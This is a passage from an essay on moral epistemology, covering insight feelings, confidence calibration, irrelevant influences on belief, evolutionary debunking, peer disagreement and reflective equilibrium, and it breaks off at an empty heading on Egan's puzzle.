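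Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, then used claims that nobody can prove. People saw a sentence such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" and had 15 seconds to unscramble the last word ("illusion"). They rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), then said whether they had felt an aha. Ratings averaged 7.21 with an aha and 6.35 without. A second sample gave nearly the same result, 7.34 and 6.52. In a further experiment, an aha made no detectable difference to the ratings of people who solved the anagram on its own and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim.

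The experimenters couldn't randomly assign people to feel an aha, so some people may have felt one because the completed sentence struck them as true. The ten-second wait doesn't rule this out, because people who solved the anagram alone had no sentence to agree with. But the experimenters did randomly assign people to wait, and those who solved the anagram together with the claim gave higher ratings (6.94) than those who waited (5.98). So something about doing a word puzzle affected their opinions on questions like free will. The effect was small. It moved the average from just below the middle of the scale to just above it, and nobody acquired a conviction this way.

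Laukkonen and colleagues relate that when someone asked the mathematician John Nash why he believed aliens were recruiting him to save the world, he said these ideas had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones, so he took them seriously. Nash had better reason than most people to trust the way his ideas came to him. He could check his mathematical ideas by writing out a proof, but he had no comparable way to check his beliefs about aliens.

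### Insight when there is no single answer

Most of these puzzles have one correct answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) compared such problems with more open-ended work. They reanalysed diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had kept for two weeks. Each evening, participants described their most creative idea, said whether it had come with an aha moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

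| Ideas | Rating that evening | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value in the later ratings. This may be because physicists can often find out whether an idea works, while writers may have no definite test for theirs. But the two groups also differed in other ways, including age, and the later ratings were still the participants' own opinions.

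In the second study, the same 100 people did both kinds of task. In one, they looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". In the other, they thought up unusual uses for things like a brick, and independent judges rated the ideas. Stronger feelings of insight went with correct answers on the word task (an average correlation of .59 within each person), but barely correlated with the judges' ratings on the unusual uses task (.16). As the feeling grew stronger, people's ratings of their own ideas rose more than three times as steeply as the judges' ratings did.

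Even if moral questions have right answers, as moral realists believe and as the puzzles in the word task do, that isn't enough to make moral insights reliable. People recognise "cheese" as an answer in the word task because they have met "cheesecake" many times, so the answer fits accurate knowledge. McGuinness and colleagues describe a theory that an aha signals that a new idea fits what a person has already absorbed, and that it misleads when what they have absorbed is wrong. If so, a moral epiphany might show only that an idea fits the values one already has. Someone who grew up despising a neighbouring people could have an aha on hearing a clever new argument for driving them out.

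### Confidence in people with radical beliefs

People also differ in how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, measured this in two groups of 381 and 417 Americans. Participants judged which of two flickering patches contained more dots and rated their confidence each time. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time, and paid people more if their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their politics.

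People who scored high on dogmatic intolerance (rigid beliefs and little patience with opposing ones) judged the dots as well as others and were no more confident on average, but their confidence was a slightly poorer guide to whether they were right. In another task, participants saw more dots after choosing. Dogmatic people lowered their confidence less than others did when the extra dots showed they had chosen wrongly, but raised it about as much when the dots showed they had chosen correctly. Dogmatism was most common at both ends of the political spectrum. More conservative participants were somewhat more confident overall, but no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

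Nobody has a political stake in dots, so pride in a cause can't easily explain these results. The results are modest, though. Differences in this ability accounted for only about 1% of the differences in dogmatism, and Rollwage and colleagues did not test whether people can tell their right moral opinions from their wrong ones. The results do show that being too confident in general is a different fault from being equally confident when right and wrong. Trusting every opinion a little less could correct the first fault but not the second, because people with the second don't know which opinions to trust less.

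### Huemer's defence of appearances

In *Moral Knowledge*, an essay based on his 2005 book, the philosopher Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that people are justified in assuming things are the way they seem unless they have specific grounds for doubting it. On this view, since it seems wrong to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others, people are justified in believing that it is wrong, without first proving that their moral intuitions are reliable. If every appearance needed independent support, nobody could trust their eyes or their memory either.

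The book *Ethical Intuitionism* adds that justification comes in degrees, and that the more obvious something seems, the more justified one initially is in believing it. Huemer uses this against philosophers who argue that nothing is good or bad. They say that goodness would have to motivate every rational being, and that nothing could do that. It would follow that enjoyment is never better than excruciating pain. Huemer finds the claim that enjoyment is sometimes better far more obvious than the claim that nothing could motivate every rational being, so he rejects their argument. One reader of the essay objected that the same reasoning would prove there are objective facts about beauty, since it seems obvious that a sunset is more beautiful than a dirty toilet. Huemer could accept that conclusion, but anyone who doubts that beauty is objective has some reason to be wary of the method.

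Huemer answers the complaint that nobody can check moral intuitions by saying that people can check them against other intuitions, just as they check memories against other memories. The comparison holds only partly, because someone who remembers paying a bill can also look for the receipt. If the man tests his ranking of loyalty against his feeling that a true friend never gives evidence against you, he is probably relying on the same source for both.

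Huemer and Locke disagree less than they seem to. Huemer thinks intuitions are fallible and lists things that distort them: self-interest, the interests of one's group, wishful thinking, a flattering self-image, and deference to tradition and religion. Any of these could be a specific ground for doubt, and the man has reason to worry about at least his flattering self-image. The two philosophers differ over where the burden of proof lies. If it seemed obvious to Paul that he should persecute Christians, and he had no specific reason to doubt it, Huemer's principle implies that he was justified in thinking so, even though he was wrong. The principle is about what people may reasonably believe to begin with, and it doesn't guarantee that their certainty will usually be correct.

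### Emotions as a trained sense of value

Peter Railton defends feeling on different grounds in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argues that emotions belong to a system that learns from experience what is good and bad for people, much as a skilled player learns to recognise a dangerous position. A feeling may therefore carry information that the person can't put into words, as Huckleberry Finn's reluctance to betray Jim apparently did. When it does, certainty adds something to the reasons the person has already weighed.

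Railton draws on a gambling experiment that Antoine Bechara and colleagues published in 1997. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. After a while they began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and the team reported that this happened before the players could say which decks were bad. Later researchers questioned players more carefully and found that they knew more than they had seemed to. Even so, the players' feelings had come to track the losses. But the players saw what they had won or lost as soon as they turned over each card, and people seldom learn the results of their moral decisions so promptly.

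Disgust is a hard case for anyone who wants to trust moral feelings. Besong's *Being Appropriately Disgusted* sets out two arguments by Daniel Kelly for giving it no weight in moral judgement. The first is that disgust developed to protect people from poisons and parasites and only later spread to foreigners and people who broke social rules, so it is not a response to right and wrong. The second is that disgust is unreliable even about poisons, because it errs on the side of caution. It also spreads by contact, so a child who hates a vegetable may refuse any food it has touched. These false alarms lower the likelihood ratio, so feeling disgust is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

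Besong agrees that disgust can go badly wrong. His example is Roger, who finds interracial marriage disgusting and condemns a colleague's marriage as immoral. But Besong thinks Kelly goes too far, and gives the example of Ed, who has a water-balloon fight with his wife that they both enjoy. Later Ed throws balloons filled with urine at her. The first fight was harmless, but Ed wronged her in the second, and Besong says the difference is that urine is an appropriate object of disgust.

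The example doesn't show, as Besong needs it to, that an onlooker's disgust is evidence of wrongdoing, which is how Roger treats his own disgust. Ed wronged his wife because *she* would be revolted, and her disgust is part of the harm, as pain would be. Someone with no sense of smell and a strong stomach could still see that he wronged her.

More generally, Besong thinks moral feelings justify beliefs in proportion to the person's practical wisdom, which he understands as a habit of reasoning well about what to do, joined with virtues such as justice and courage. This plausibly explains why Roger's disgust counts for little, but Roger probably considers himself wise. Barclay thought the inner light would convince any well-disposed mind, and an earlier writer, John Smith, said that only people who had defiled their souls could doubt what shone so brightly to good men. Anyone can use a rule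 like that to dismiss their critics. Besong says, though, that wisdom is a habit that shows over a long period, so other people have some evidence of it besides a person's opinion of himself. They can ask, for example, how Roger's confident judgements about people have turned out.

### When moral feelings deserve weight

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses and admired their hunches, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent years documenting the errors of confident people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable when a situation has regular patterns and a person has had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is not a good guide to whether those conditions hold.

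A moral feeling is better evidence when it comes from long practice with similar cases. A mother who has raised three children has seen thousands of times how a child takes a sharp remark. If she feels that what her brother just said to his son was cruel, her feeling deserves weight even if she can't say what was wrong with it. She has had far less practice with questions about strangers abroad, people not yet born, or animals unlike any she has lived with, so she should trust her feelings about them less, however strong they are.

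Even people with plenty of practice at making moral decisions often get poor feedback on them. The people a decision harms may never find out who harmed them, or may be too frightened to complain. A person who chooses one course never sees how the other would have turned out. And observing the consequences of a decision doesn't show how much they matter. The mother can learn that a lie spared her daughter a week of misery, but she can't tell from watching her daughter whether that was worth the deception.

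The feedback people get soonest is other people's approval, which tells them what their group approves of. Decety and colleagues note that information about what most people do profoundly influences what people consider moral. If nearly everyone Roger knows shares his disgust, they will have rewarded it since he was a child. He will feel surer every year, even though no experience of the couples it concerns has informed his disgust.

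Each time the man who has lied for his friends did so, a friend thanked him, and the person he deceived usually never knew. His twenty years of experience may have made him a good judge of what his friends need from him, but it has taught him very little about how his lies harmed anyone else. Although long experience would normally count in his favour, his certainty about loyalty and honesty can't count for much until he understands that harm.

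## Do upbringing and disagreement give reason to doubt one's values?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic claims, which are true because of what their words mean (such as "all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic claims, whose truth also depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he probably accepted it because he had gone to Oxford. He found this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

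The same thought is more disturbing about values, because people acquire many of them before they are old enough to consider any others. Suppose the man who has lied for his friends for twenty years grew up in a neighbourhood where everyone despised informers. If he had grown up in a strict Quaker family across town, he would probably put honesty first. The argument that he should doubt his ranking runs as follows:

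1. His upbringing influenced his belief that loyalty matters more than honesty.
2. Where he grew up has no bearing on whether loyalty does matter more.
3. People should be less confident of a belief if something with no bearing on its truth influenced it.
4. He should therefore be less confident that loyalty matters more.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor an irrelevant influence on a belief if it influenced the belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. The same factor can be relevant to one belief and irrelevant to another. For example, being born in San Francisco may have shaped a person's opinions about gay rights without being evidence for them, but it is excellent evidence about where that person was born.

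The third premise is too strong. Almost every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, so the premise would require people to doubt nearly everything. Cohen himself did not think such beliefs were generally irrational, and he suggested setting the worry aside. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, holding that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count it as luck that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you could not reasonably conclude that you were lucky to have had a well-informed hypnotist.

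### Is the real problem disagreement?

White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with an example. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief, so telling someone what caused their belief is not by itself a criticism.

White argues that Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and that the irrelevant influence in cases like his gives no reason for doubt by itself. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think they would reject the distinction if it had any. White accepts that Cohen should still worry. But he thinks the best explanation is that intelligent people would come out of Harvard believing the opposite, so the worry is still about disagreement.

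Vavova answers that people can have reason to distrust a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, the citizens' agreement would give none of them reason to trust their beliefs. She treats irrelevant influences and disagreement as two kinds of evidence that one has made a mistake. They often suggest different mistakes. When two people disagree about a sum, one of them has probably just miscalculated, while an upbringing can distort many beliefs in the same direction. White seems right that an influence is not evidence of a mistake until there is some reason to think it misleading, but disagreement is only one possible reason.

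### When an influence should worry someone

Vavova illustrates her own view with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. On the way home you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write that half of the videos contained hidden images that made people read the data in a particular way, but they can't tell you which video you saw.

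You might have been in the half that didn't see the hidden images. But it would be unreasonable to reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it does, so I can't have seen them." You know there is a 50% chance that your mind was tampered with. An experimenter who read the same data could reasonably dismiss that possibility in her own case, because she has no evidence of it.

Suppose, for example, that people normally reach the right conclusion from such data nine times in ten, but only five times in ten if they saw the hidden images. Before the message arrived, you could reasonably have been 90% confident. Now you don't know whether you saw the images, so your confidence should fall to 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%.

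According to Vavova's principle, people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. How much they should revise depends on how likely the influence on their belief is to have misled them, and how badly.

The principle has different implications for different versions of Cohen's story. Cohen says he thought, even after graduating, that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a truth about the distinction, one of the schools was leading its students into error, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. So he should have been less confident. But suppose that W. V. Quine, who attacked the distinction at Harvard, had been mesmerising, and A. J. Ayer at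 Oxford very dull. Then Cohen would have had some reason to think that Quine's charm had misled Harvard's students, and he could have kept his belief without first assuming it was true.

For the man who lies for his friends, the question is whether he has independent reason to think his neighbourhood was a bad place to learn about honesty. He may well have one. If the police there were corrupt, people had good reason to despise informers, but that reason would not support lying to an honest employer. If he has only a vague suspicion, his may be what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a grey case, where learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that it still gives the person a reason to investigate further.

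### Independent of what?

Vavova admits that philosophers have more work to do on what counts as independent. With values, the answer can determine whether someone has reason to doubt them. Suppose Roger, who condemns interracial marriage out of disgust, learns that most people raised elsewhere feel no such disgust, and wonders whether his town taught him badly.

If Roger relies on all his moral beliefs when he judges his upbringing, he can reason that interracial marriage is wrong, that his town taught him this, and that it therefore taught him well. People could defend any upbringing this way, even one designed by a fanatic.

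If he sets aside all his moral beliefs, he can still establish many facts, for example that these couples are as happy as others and that his neighbours' stories about them were false. But he can't conclude either that his town misled him about right and wrong or that it taught him well, because he no longer has any view about whether happiness or false accusations matter.

The test is useful only if he sets aside some of his moral beliefs and keeps others. If he suspends his opinion of interracial marriage and the disgust behind it, he may still believe that it is unfair to condemn people who harm nobody. He can then see that his town taught him to do that. *Worldviews, Moral Seemings, and Moral Epistemology* (Evans, 2020) describes someone in this position, who grew up in a racist society and may still see people of another race as untrustworthy, but has learned to discount the impression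 as a product of bias.

A sceptic will ask why Roger may keep his belief about fairness, which he learned in the same town. He could answer that people from many other places share it, and that he has no particular reason to think his neighbours got it wrong. White, much like Huemer, worries that demanding independent proof would leave people doubting everything. Vavova's principle requires people to revise their beliefs only when they have a positive reason to think they are mistaken, so it doesn't demand such proof.

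A drawback of Vavova's principle is that it doesn't require people to revise a belief that all their others rest on. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by. Similarly, someone whose values all rest on one doctrine could never get independent evidence against it. A man who believes that an action is right only if his leader commands it would judge unfairness, cruelty and broken promises by whether the leader had commanded them. The principle doesn't imply that his confidence is reasonable, but it gives him no reason to lower it. It works better for people like Roger, whose values come from several sources and can therefore conflict.

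### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution influences values much more broadly than a neighbourhood does. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection gave people basic evaluative tendencies, such as feeling that a child's need calls for help. Culture and reflection have shaped human values since, but Street points out that reflection must start from some of the values people already hold. If natural selection contaminated those, the results of reflection would be contaminated too.

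Her target is moral realism. She asks realists how natural selection was related to the moral facts they believe in, and presents a dilemma:

- *There was no relation.* Selection then pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but it would be an astonishing coincidence.
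- *Selection favoured people who could detect moral facts.* This is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation. Parents who felt they ought to protect their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not the feeling was correct.

Street thinks people should give up realism rather than their values, since there is no coincidence to explain if what is valuable ultimately depends on what people value. Someone who accepts this can still be wrong about particular values, for example by misunderstanding what their other values imply.

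The best-known realist reply is that a third factor explains both the moral facts and people's beliefs about them, so it is no accident that some of those beliefs are correct. Evans describes two versions. David Enoch starts from the claim that survival is good. Selection gave people values that helped them survive, so it pushed them roughly towards the truth, even though truth played no part in the process. Erik Wielenberg thinks that any creature able to reason has moral rights, and that the same ability leads creatures to believe they have rights.

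Debunkers object that these replies beg the question. Enoch assumes that survival is good, but Street says selection would have given people that sort of belief whether or not it was true. Roger would be reasoning the same way if he argued that interracial marriage is wrong, so his town must have taught him well.

Evans thinks the replies are legitimate in principle, but he doubts both of these versions. He finds the goodness of survival too thin a basis for a reply, and notes that Wielenberg's account would not explain why infants and people with dementia have rights. He thinks it would be unfair to rely on moral beliefs only if the debunkers had already shown that those beliefs are unreliable, and that they have shown only that there is something to explain. He also suspects that their argument gets much of its force from the further assumption that nothing exists beyond the natural world.

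To claim that natural selection probably led people away from the moral truth, debunkers need some idea of what that truth is. Someone who sets aside every value can't say whether caring for one's children is likely to be right or mistaken. So Street's argument gives the realist something difficult to explain, but it gives an ordinary person little reason to doubt one value more than another.

A narrower argument may be more useful. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whose work Evans draws on, says people are naturally indifferent or even hostile to strangers. Natural selection would probably have favoured this attitude whether or not strangers matter less. Many people also have an independent reason to distrust it, because they believe suffering is bad and can see that strangers suffer as their friends do. The man has always given his friends' troubles more weight than those of the people he deceives,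 and he could reasonably start by doubting that attitude.

### Claims too certain to give up

Evans holds that some moral knowledge is as certain as mathematics. If an argument from evolution seemed to show that nobody can trust arithmetic, a sensible person would still believe that two and two make four, and assume that the argument contained an error. Evans thinks people may treat arguments against their most certain moral beliefs the same way, even if they can't find the error.

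The reasoning is sound when a belief really conflicts with an argument. If an argument has three unrelated premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. If the argument implies that torturing a child for fun is fine, rejecting a premise makes far more sense than accepting that conclusion.

But debunkers usually argue that nobody is entitled to be sure torture is wrong, not that torture is fine. Their conclusion could be true even if torture is wrong. To answer them, a person would have to be more certain of *knowing* that torturing a child is wrong than of the debunkers' premises. Many people are, but the claim to know is about their own reliability as well as about torture, and it is more open to dispute than the claim that torture is wrong.

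The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects more harshly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards attempts to show that people have a faculty for basic moral knowledge as essentially dogmatism, a way of insisting on one's most cherished moral beliefs to avoid defending them. This would fairly describe Roger if he said that nothing could be more certain than the wrongness of interracial marriage. His certainty can't protect that belief from doubt, because he has independent evidence that his town would have made him certain whether or not the belief was true.

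People who are certain that it is wrong to torture a child for fun are in a better position. They would find it hard to name a decent upbringing that would have taught them the opposite, and when they set the belief aside, they find nothing that counts against it. Few moral beliefs are this secure. The man may know beyond reasonable doubt that loyalty matters and that deceiving people needs a justification, but he can't claim to be as certain about which matters more.

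### Disagreeing with an equal

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives a standard example of disagreement. Two friends finish dinner and work out in their heads what each of them owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and neither has been right more often than the other. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally likely to get it right. Christensen thinks each friend should now be much less confident in their own answer, and about equally confident in the two answers. Views of this kind are called conciliatory.

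Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), gives a more exact rule. Before doing the sum, each friend should estimate how likely they are to be the one who is right if the two disagree. If they then do disagree, each should have that much confidence in their own answer. For peers, that is 50%.

Philosophers who hold a steadfast view think people may sometimes keep their confidence even when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended a view like this in 2005, though he later moved away from it. If the bill does come to $43 each, the friend who got $43 has responded correctly to the evidence, and it can seem odd for that friend to abandon a correct calculation because the other made a mistake. But the other friend is just as sure of having calculated correctly, so neither can safely apply the steadfast view without knowing who is right.

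Conciliatory views don't require people to give way to everybody. If one friend said that they each owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably assume that the first was joking or unwell. The reason for dismissing the answer wouldn't depend on the calculation, since anyone can see that a share can't be bigger than the total.

### Who is a peer about values?

The friends can check their past answers with a calculator. Sarah McGrath points out in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that people have no comparable way to check someone's record on moral questions. They can check a weather forecaster's predictions by looking out of the window, but they have to rely on their own moral opinions to judge whether someone usually gets moral questions right.

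Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and needn't treat her as a peer. Elga thinks that if Ann set aside every related question as well as abortion itself, she would have no definite opinion about which of them was the better judge.

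This keeps conciliatory views from making people give up most of their controversial opinions, but Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way. The mother who runs her grown son's life can likewise observe that everyone who criticises her also overrates independence, and conclude that they are poor judges of families. The more unusual someone's values are, the fewer people they must count as peers.

Elga's reply is most convincing when two people disagree about almost everything, but many moral disputes are narrower. The man may have a sister who grew up in the same house, loves the same friends, and agrees with him about nearly everything else, but thinks his lies are indefensible. If he would have called her judgement as good as his own before the subject came up, he can't reasonably downgrade it merely because she disagrees with him. On Elga's rule, he should be about 50% confident that he is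 right. McGrath argues that people don't know a disputed moral claim is true if they have no more reason to think their opponents are mistaken than to think they themselves are. By that standard, the man doesn't know that loyalty comes first, even if it does.

He might say that his sister is biased because one of his lies once embarrassed her. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns that people can dismiss their opponents this way less often than they would like. Showing that someone is biased takes more evidence than people usually have, and they are poor at judging bias. Pronin and Kugler found that people tend to look for bias in other people's behaviour but examine their own thoughts and conclude that they themselves are unbiased. The man has also benefited from his friends' gratitude for twenty years, which is at least as good a reason to suspect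 him of bias as his sister's embarrassment is to suspect her.

Before counting a disagreement against their values, people should check that it is about values. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He asked the Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, how much they would take to burn theirs, and they were horrified. Evans observes that both peoples cared what happened to a father's body. They may have disagreed only about which treatment showed respect.

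The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other disagreements that need not be about basic values. People who disagree about abortion or the death penalty may have different beliefs about God or what a policy would achieve, and fear or self-interest may distort someone's judgement. There is also evidence that people everywhere value things like fairness, loyalty and avoiding harm, but they often rank these values differently. Some people accept that execution deters nobody but still think it is the fitting punishment for certain crimes. A study of crime rates would not settle their dispute with opponents who accept the same facts. The man's dispute with his sister is of this kind, since both value loyalty and honesty.

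### Wrongs that a whole society overlooks

Talking to one's neighbours will not reveal a mistake that all of them share. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing serious wrongs on a large scale without knowing it. One of his two arguments is that most other societies have done so, and ours is unlikely to be an exception.

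People in many past societies kept slaves, persecuted religious minorities or denied women most legal rights, and many of them saw nothing wrong with it. Opinion can also change quickly. Until recently, the dominant view in the United States and Europe was that homosexuality is morally impure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

A society that permits slavery and one that condemns it can't both be right, so at least one whole society has been confident but terribly mistaken. This holds even if, as one might object, Williams has to rely on present values to condemn the past. If those values are as unreliable as he suggests, perhaps the slave-owners were right, but then our own society is seriously wrong about slavery.

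A better objection is that our society may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. In many countries, people harmed by a practice can now vote, publish and go to court, and most slaves could do none of these things. This is an independent reason to expect fewer mistakes like slavery. These rights give much less protection to animals, people not yet born, and foreigners affected by a country's policies, because they can't vote there. Earlier societies could also point to ways they had improved on their ancestors. For example, the Romans were proud of having suppressed human sacrifice, though they still crucified slaves.

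Williams's other argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society could be badly wrong in many ways, including in its treatment of animals, prisoners, the distant poor and future generations. Even if each mistake is unlikely, the chance that a society is making at least one of them may be high. With ten possible mistakes that are independent and each 5% likely, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That figure depends heavily on how the mistakes are related. It falls to 5% if they would all stem from a single error, so that a society makes either all ten or none, and rises to 50% if no two of them could occur together.

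Together the two arguments make it reasonable to suspect that our society is doing something seriously wrong. The historical argument can't support a precise probability, though, because past societies often inherited slavery and its justifications from their neighbours, so they aren't independent cases, and because people are more likely to remember the societies that behaved atrociously.

Neither argument shows which values are wrong, so each gives only slight reason to doubt any particular one. If a person holds 100 moral beliefs and three are mistaken, each is still 97% likely to be right, provided nothing distinguishes the mistaken ones. Past mistakes do suggest where to be more doubtful, because slave-owners and husbands benefited from the practices they approved of, and the people who suffered had little chance to object. Factory farming fits that description closely, and the man's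 lies fit it on a smaller scale.

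## Can reflection correct one's most basic values?

Reflection can correct many moral mistakes, because they rest on a rumour or on a failure to notice what a principle implies. But people can only judge their values by the values they already have. A basic value, one that doesn't depend on any other, may be among those they use to judge the rest, so it is hard to see how reflection could expose a mistake in it.

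### Adjusting principles and judgements

The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known method of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight calls the method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and thinks many philosophers use it without saying so.

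The man who has lied for his friends for twenty years could apply it to loyalty as follows:

1. *He collects his considered judgements.* These are moral judgements he made when he was well informed and calm and had nothing to gain. He is sure, for example, that he was right to tell a friend's violent ex-husband that he didn't know where she was living. He leaves out an opinion he formed at two in the morning with another friend in tears.
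2. *He looks for a principle that would explain them.* He settles on "A person may lie whenever a friend needs it."
3. *He tries the principle on other cases.* A friend who has been stealing from an employer wants an alibi. If the man provides it, the employer will sack an innocent cashier. The principle permits the lie, but he is sure it would be wrong to let the cashier take the blame.
4. *He gives something up.* He could keep the principle and decide that the cashier is just unlucky. But he is more certain about the cashier than about the principle, so he adds "unless the lie harms someone who has done nothing to deserve it."
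5. *He applies the new principle to his other judgements.* He once told a friend's wife that her husband had spent the weekend fishing, when he had spent it with another woman. The man has always considered this a kindness, but the wife stayed for years in a marriage she would otherwise have left. He can't find any difference between her and the cashier that would excuse the lie, so this time he changes his judgement and keeps the principle.

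Someone who starts out thinking that loyalty always comes first may revise his principles and judgements until they agree, and come to think that it often doesn't. He would then have changed his mind using only values he already had.

If he had only tidied up the opinions he started with, he would have reached what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. Rawls wanted a wide one, which also requires people to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and anything relevant from subjects such as psychology and economics. He doubted that anyone could finish this process. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added that these wider theories need some independent support. Suppose the man believes that most wives would rather not know. That belief might justify his old opinion of the fishing story, but not if his only reason for believing it is that he wants to think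 the story was kind.

Philosophers disagree about which judgements reflection should start from. Rawls set aside those that people make hesitantly or while upset. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence in a judgement is no reason to ignore it from the outset, since reflection can reject it later. Knight gives the example of someone on the far right who feels faintly attracted to equality. Rawls's filter would remove the judgements most likely to correct him. It would also have removed Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim, which was confused and upsetting, but kept his confident belief that helping Jim escape was theft. Raz seems right about such cases. The filter protects people from decisions they make in a panic, but it also favours whatever their upbringing has made them sure of.

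Careful thought doesn't remove every distortion. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that people who know about this effect can allow for it, for instance by going through the cases again in a different order. This is sensible, but it only helps with distortions that people have heard of.

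### A coherent Caligula

The cashier could change the man's mind because he already cared about what happened to her. Sharon Street, who also devised the Darwinian dilemma, takes from Allan Gibbard the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who has no such concern. He values torturing people for fun above everything else. He knows all the facts, including exactly how his victims feel, he reasons perfectly, and none of his other values conflicts with this one.

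If this Caligula looked for a reflective equilibrium, he would find that he was already in one, because his principle and his judgements about cases all favour more torture. When he hears the argument that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, he can agree without giving up any of his views, because that is what he enjoys about it.

Street accepts that the coherent Caligula is making no mistake. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on that person's own values, so he has reason to torture people, and everyone else has reason to stop him. Many people find this hard to accept. Street answers that they are picturing an ordinary cruel man, who would have other feelings that an argument could appeal to. When one imagines the coherent Caligula in detail, he seems more like an alien, and it becomes less obvious that he has overlooked something. A moral realist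 will say that he has overlooked the most important thing there is, but has to add that he could reflect forever without noticing it.

### Faultless reflection from a bad start

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Kelly and McGrath use cases like this to object to the method. They imagine a person who starts with the considered judgement that people are morally required to kill someone at random from time to time. He is calm and confident about it and has nothing to gain. He follows the method without error and still believes it at the end. He surely isn't justified in believing it, so following the method correctly can't be enough to make a moral belief reasonable. Whether the final belief is reasonable depends heavily on whether the starting judgements were, and the method includes no way to find that out.

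Most defenders of the method reject an obvious remedy, which is to admit only judgements that are already justified. They object that people would have to decide which moral judgements are justified before they had thought about morality.

A better reply accepts that the method can fail. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist so committed to denying climate change that he reaches unreasonable findings despite apparently following scientific procedure. Nobody would abandon scientific procedure because of such a scientist. T. M. Scanlon, another defender, says we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium without accepting that they are justified in believing the result. When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon recommends going back to the point where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there.

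This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the method is worthless. A person who has compared his principles with many cases and arguments usually has a more credible view than someone who hasn't. But the comparison with science is too generous, because the scientist keeps encountering measurements he has to explain away, while the random killer has nothing to explain away unless another of his moral judgements condemns the killing. Scanlon's advice also doesn't reassure anyone worried about their own starting point. If the killer goes back to the point where he first disagreed with everyone else, it will seem to him that he made the better decision.

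### Egan's puzzle

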